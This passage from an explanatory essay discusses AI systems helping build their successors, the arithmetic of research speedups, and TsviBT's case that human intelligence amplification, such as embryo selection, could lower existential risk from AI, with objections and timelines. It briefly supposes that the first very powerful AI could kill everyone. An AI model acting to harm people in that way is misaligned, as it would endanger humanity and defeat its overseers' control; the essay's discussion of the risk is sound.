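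AI companies have begun to use AI in this kind of loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists minor examples, such as AI that found better ways to train neural networks and AI that helped write code for new AI systems. The leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI do more of the work of building its successor.

The formula for faster thinking implies that the effect could be modest at first. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to cut the total time in half, and that total includes the time researchers spend waiting for computers to finish. AI's share of the work could grow rapidly while research sped up only a little, so nobody could tell from that growth whether an explosion was coming.

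### Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

Some people want to raise human intelligence because they fear what a self-improving machine might do. TsviBT, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that more intelligent people would make it less likely that AI kills everyone. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

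The main argument is that doing good with a powerful technology takes more thought than doing harm. A surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next, while anyone with a knife can injure a patient. If the first extremely powerful AI could kill everyone, researchers would have to work out how to make it safe beforehand, because they would have no chance to learn from their mistakes. TsviBT thinks nobody has good enough ideas for this yet. Enhanced people might also cure diseases and invent useful things, which would give others less reason to risk building a dangerous AI.

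TsviBT also applies the reversal test from philosophy. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so a higher level is probably safer.

One objection is that some of the enhanced people would build dangerous AI themselves, and sooner. TsviBT replies that more intelligent developers would find the danger easier to see. This assumes that the danger is as clear as TsviBT believes, but very able people already disagree about it. TsviBT also acknowledges that intelligence can help people find excuses for what they want to do. Intelligence could help both the people who make AI safer and the people who make it more powerful, and the reversal test does not settle which group it would help more.

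Even if enhancement would help, it may come too late. A child whose parents chose an embryo in late 2026 would turn 25 in about 2052. Thorstad cites two surveys published in 2016 in which the typical AI researcher gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by the end of the 2050s. AI has advanced rapidly since then.

A single round of embryo selection would also produce few extra geniuses. If 10,000 children a year came from the best of ten embryos, about 40 of them would have an IQ of 145 or more, compared with about 14 without selection. A country of 60 million already has about 80,000 such people. Enhancement would make a large difference to AI safety only if it were much more widespread or much more powerful. TsviBT hopes for more powerful methods, such as repeated selection, but nobody can yet use them safely.

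TsviBT notes that Yudkowsky, who also recommends enhancement as a way out, assumes that people will first delay the most powerful AI. The delay would have to last for decades, unless someone found a treatment that worked in adults. If Thorstad is right that machines will improve themselves only slowly, enhanced people would have more time to help, but they would also have less danger to prevent.
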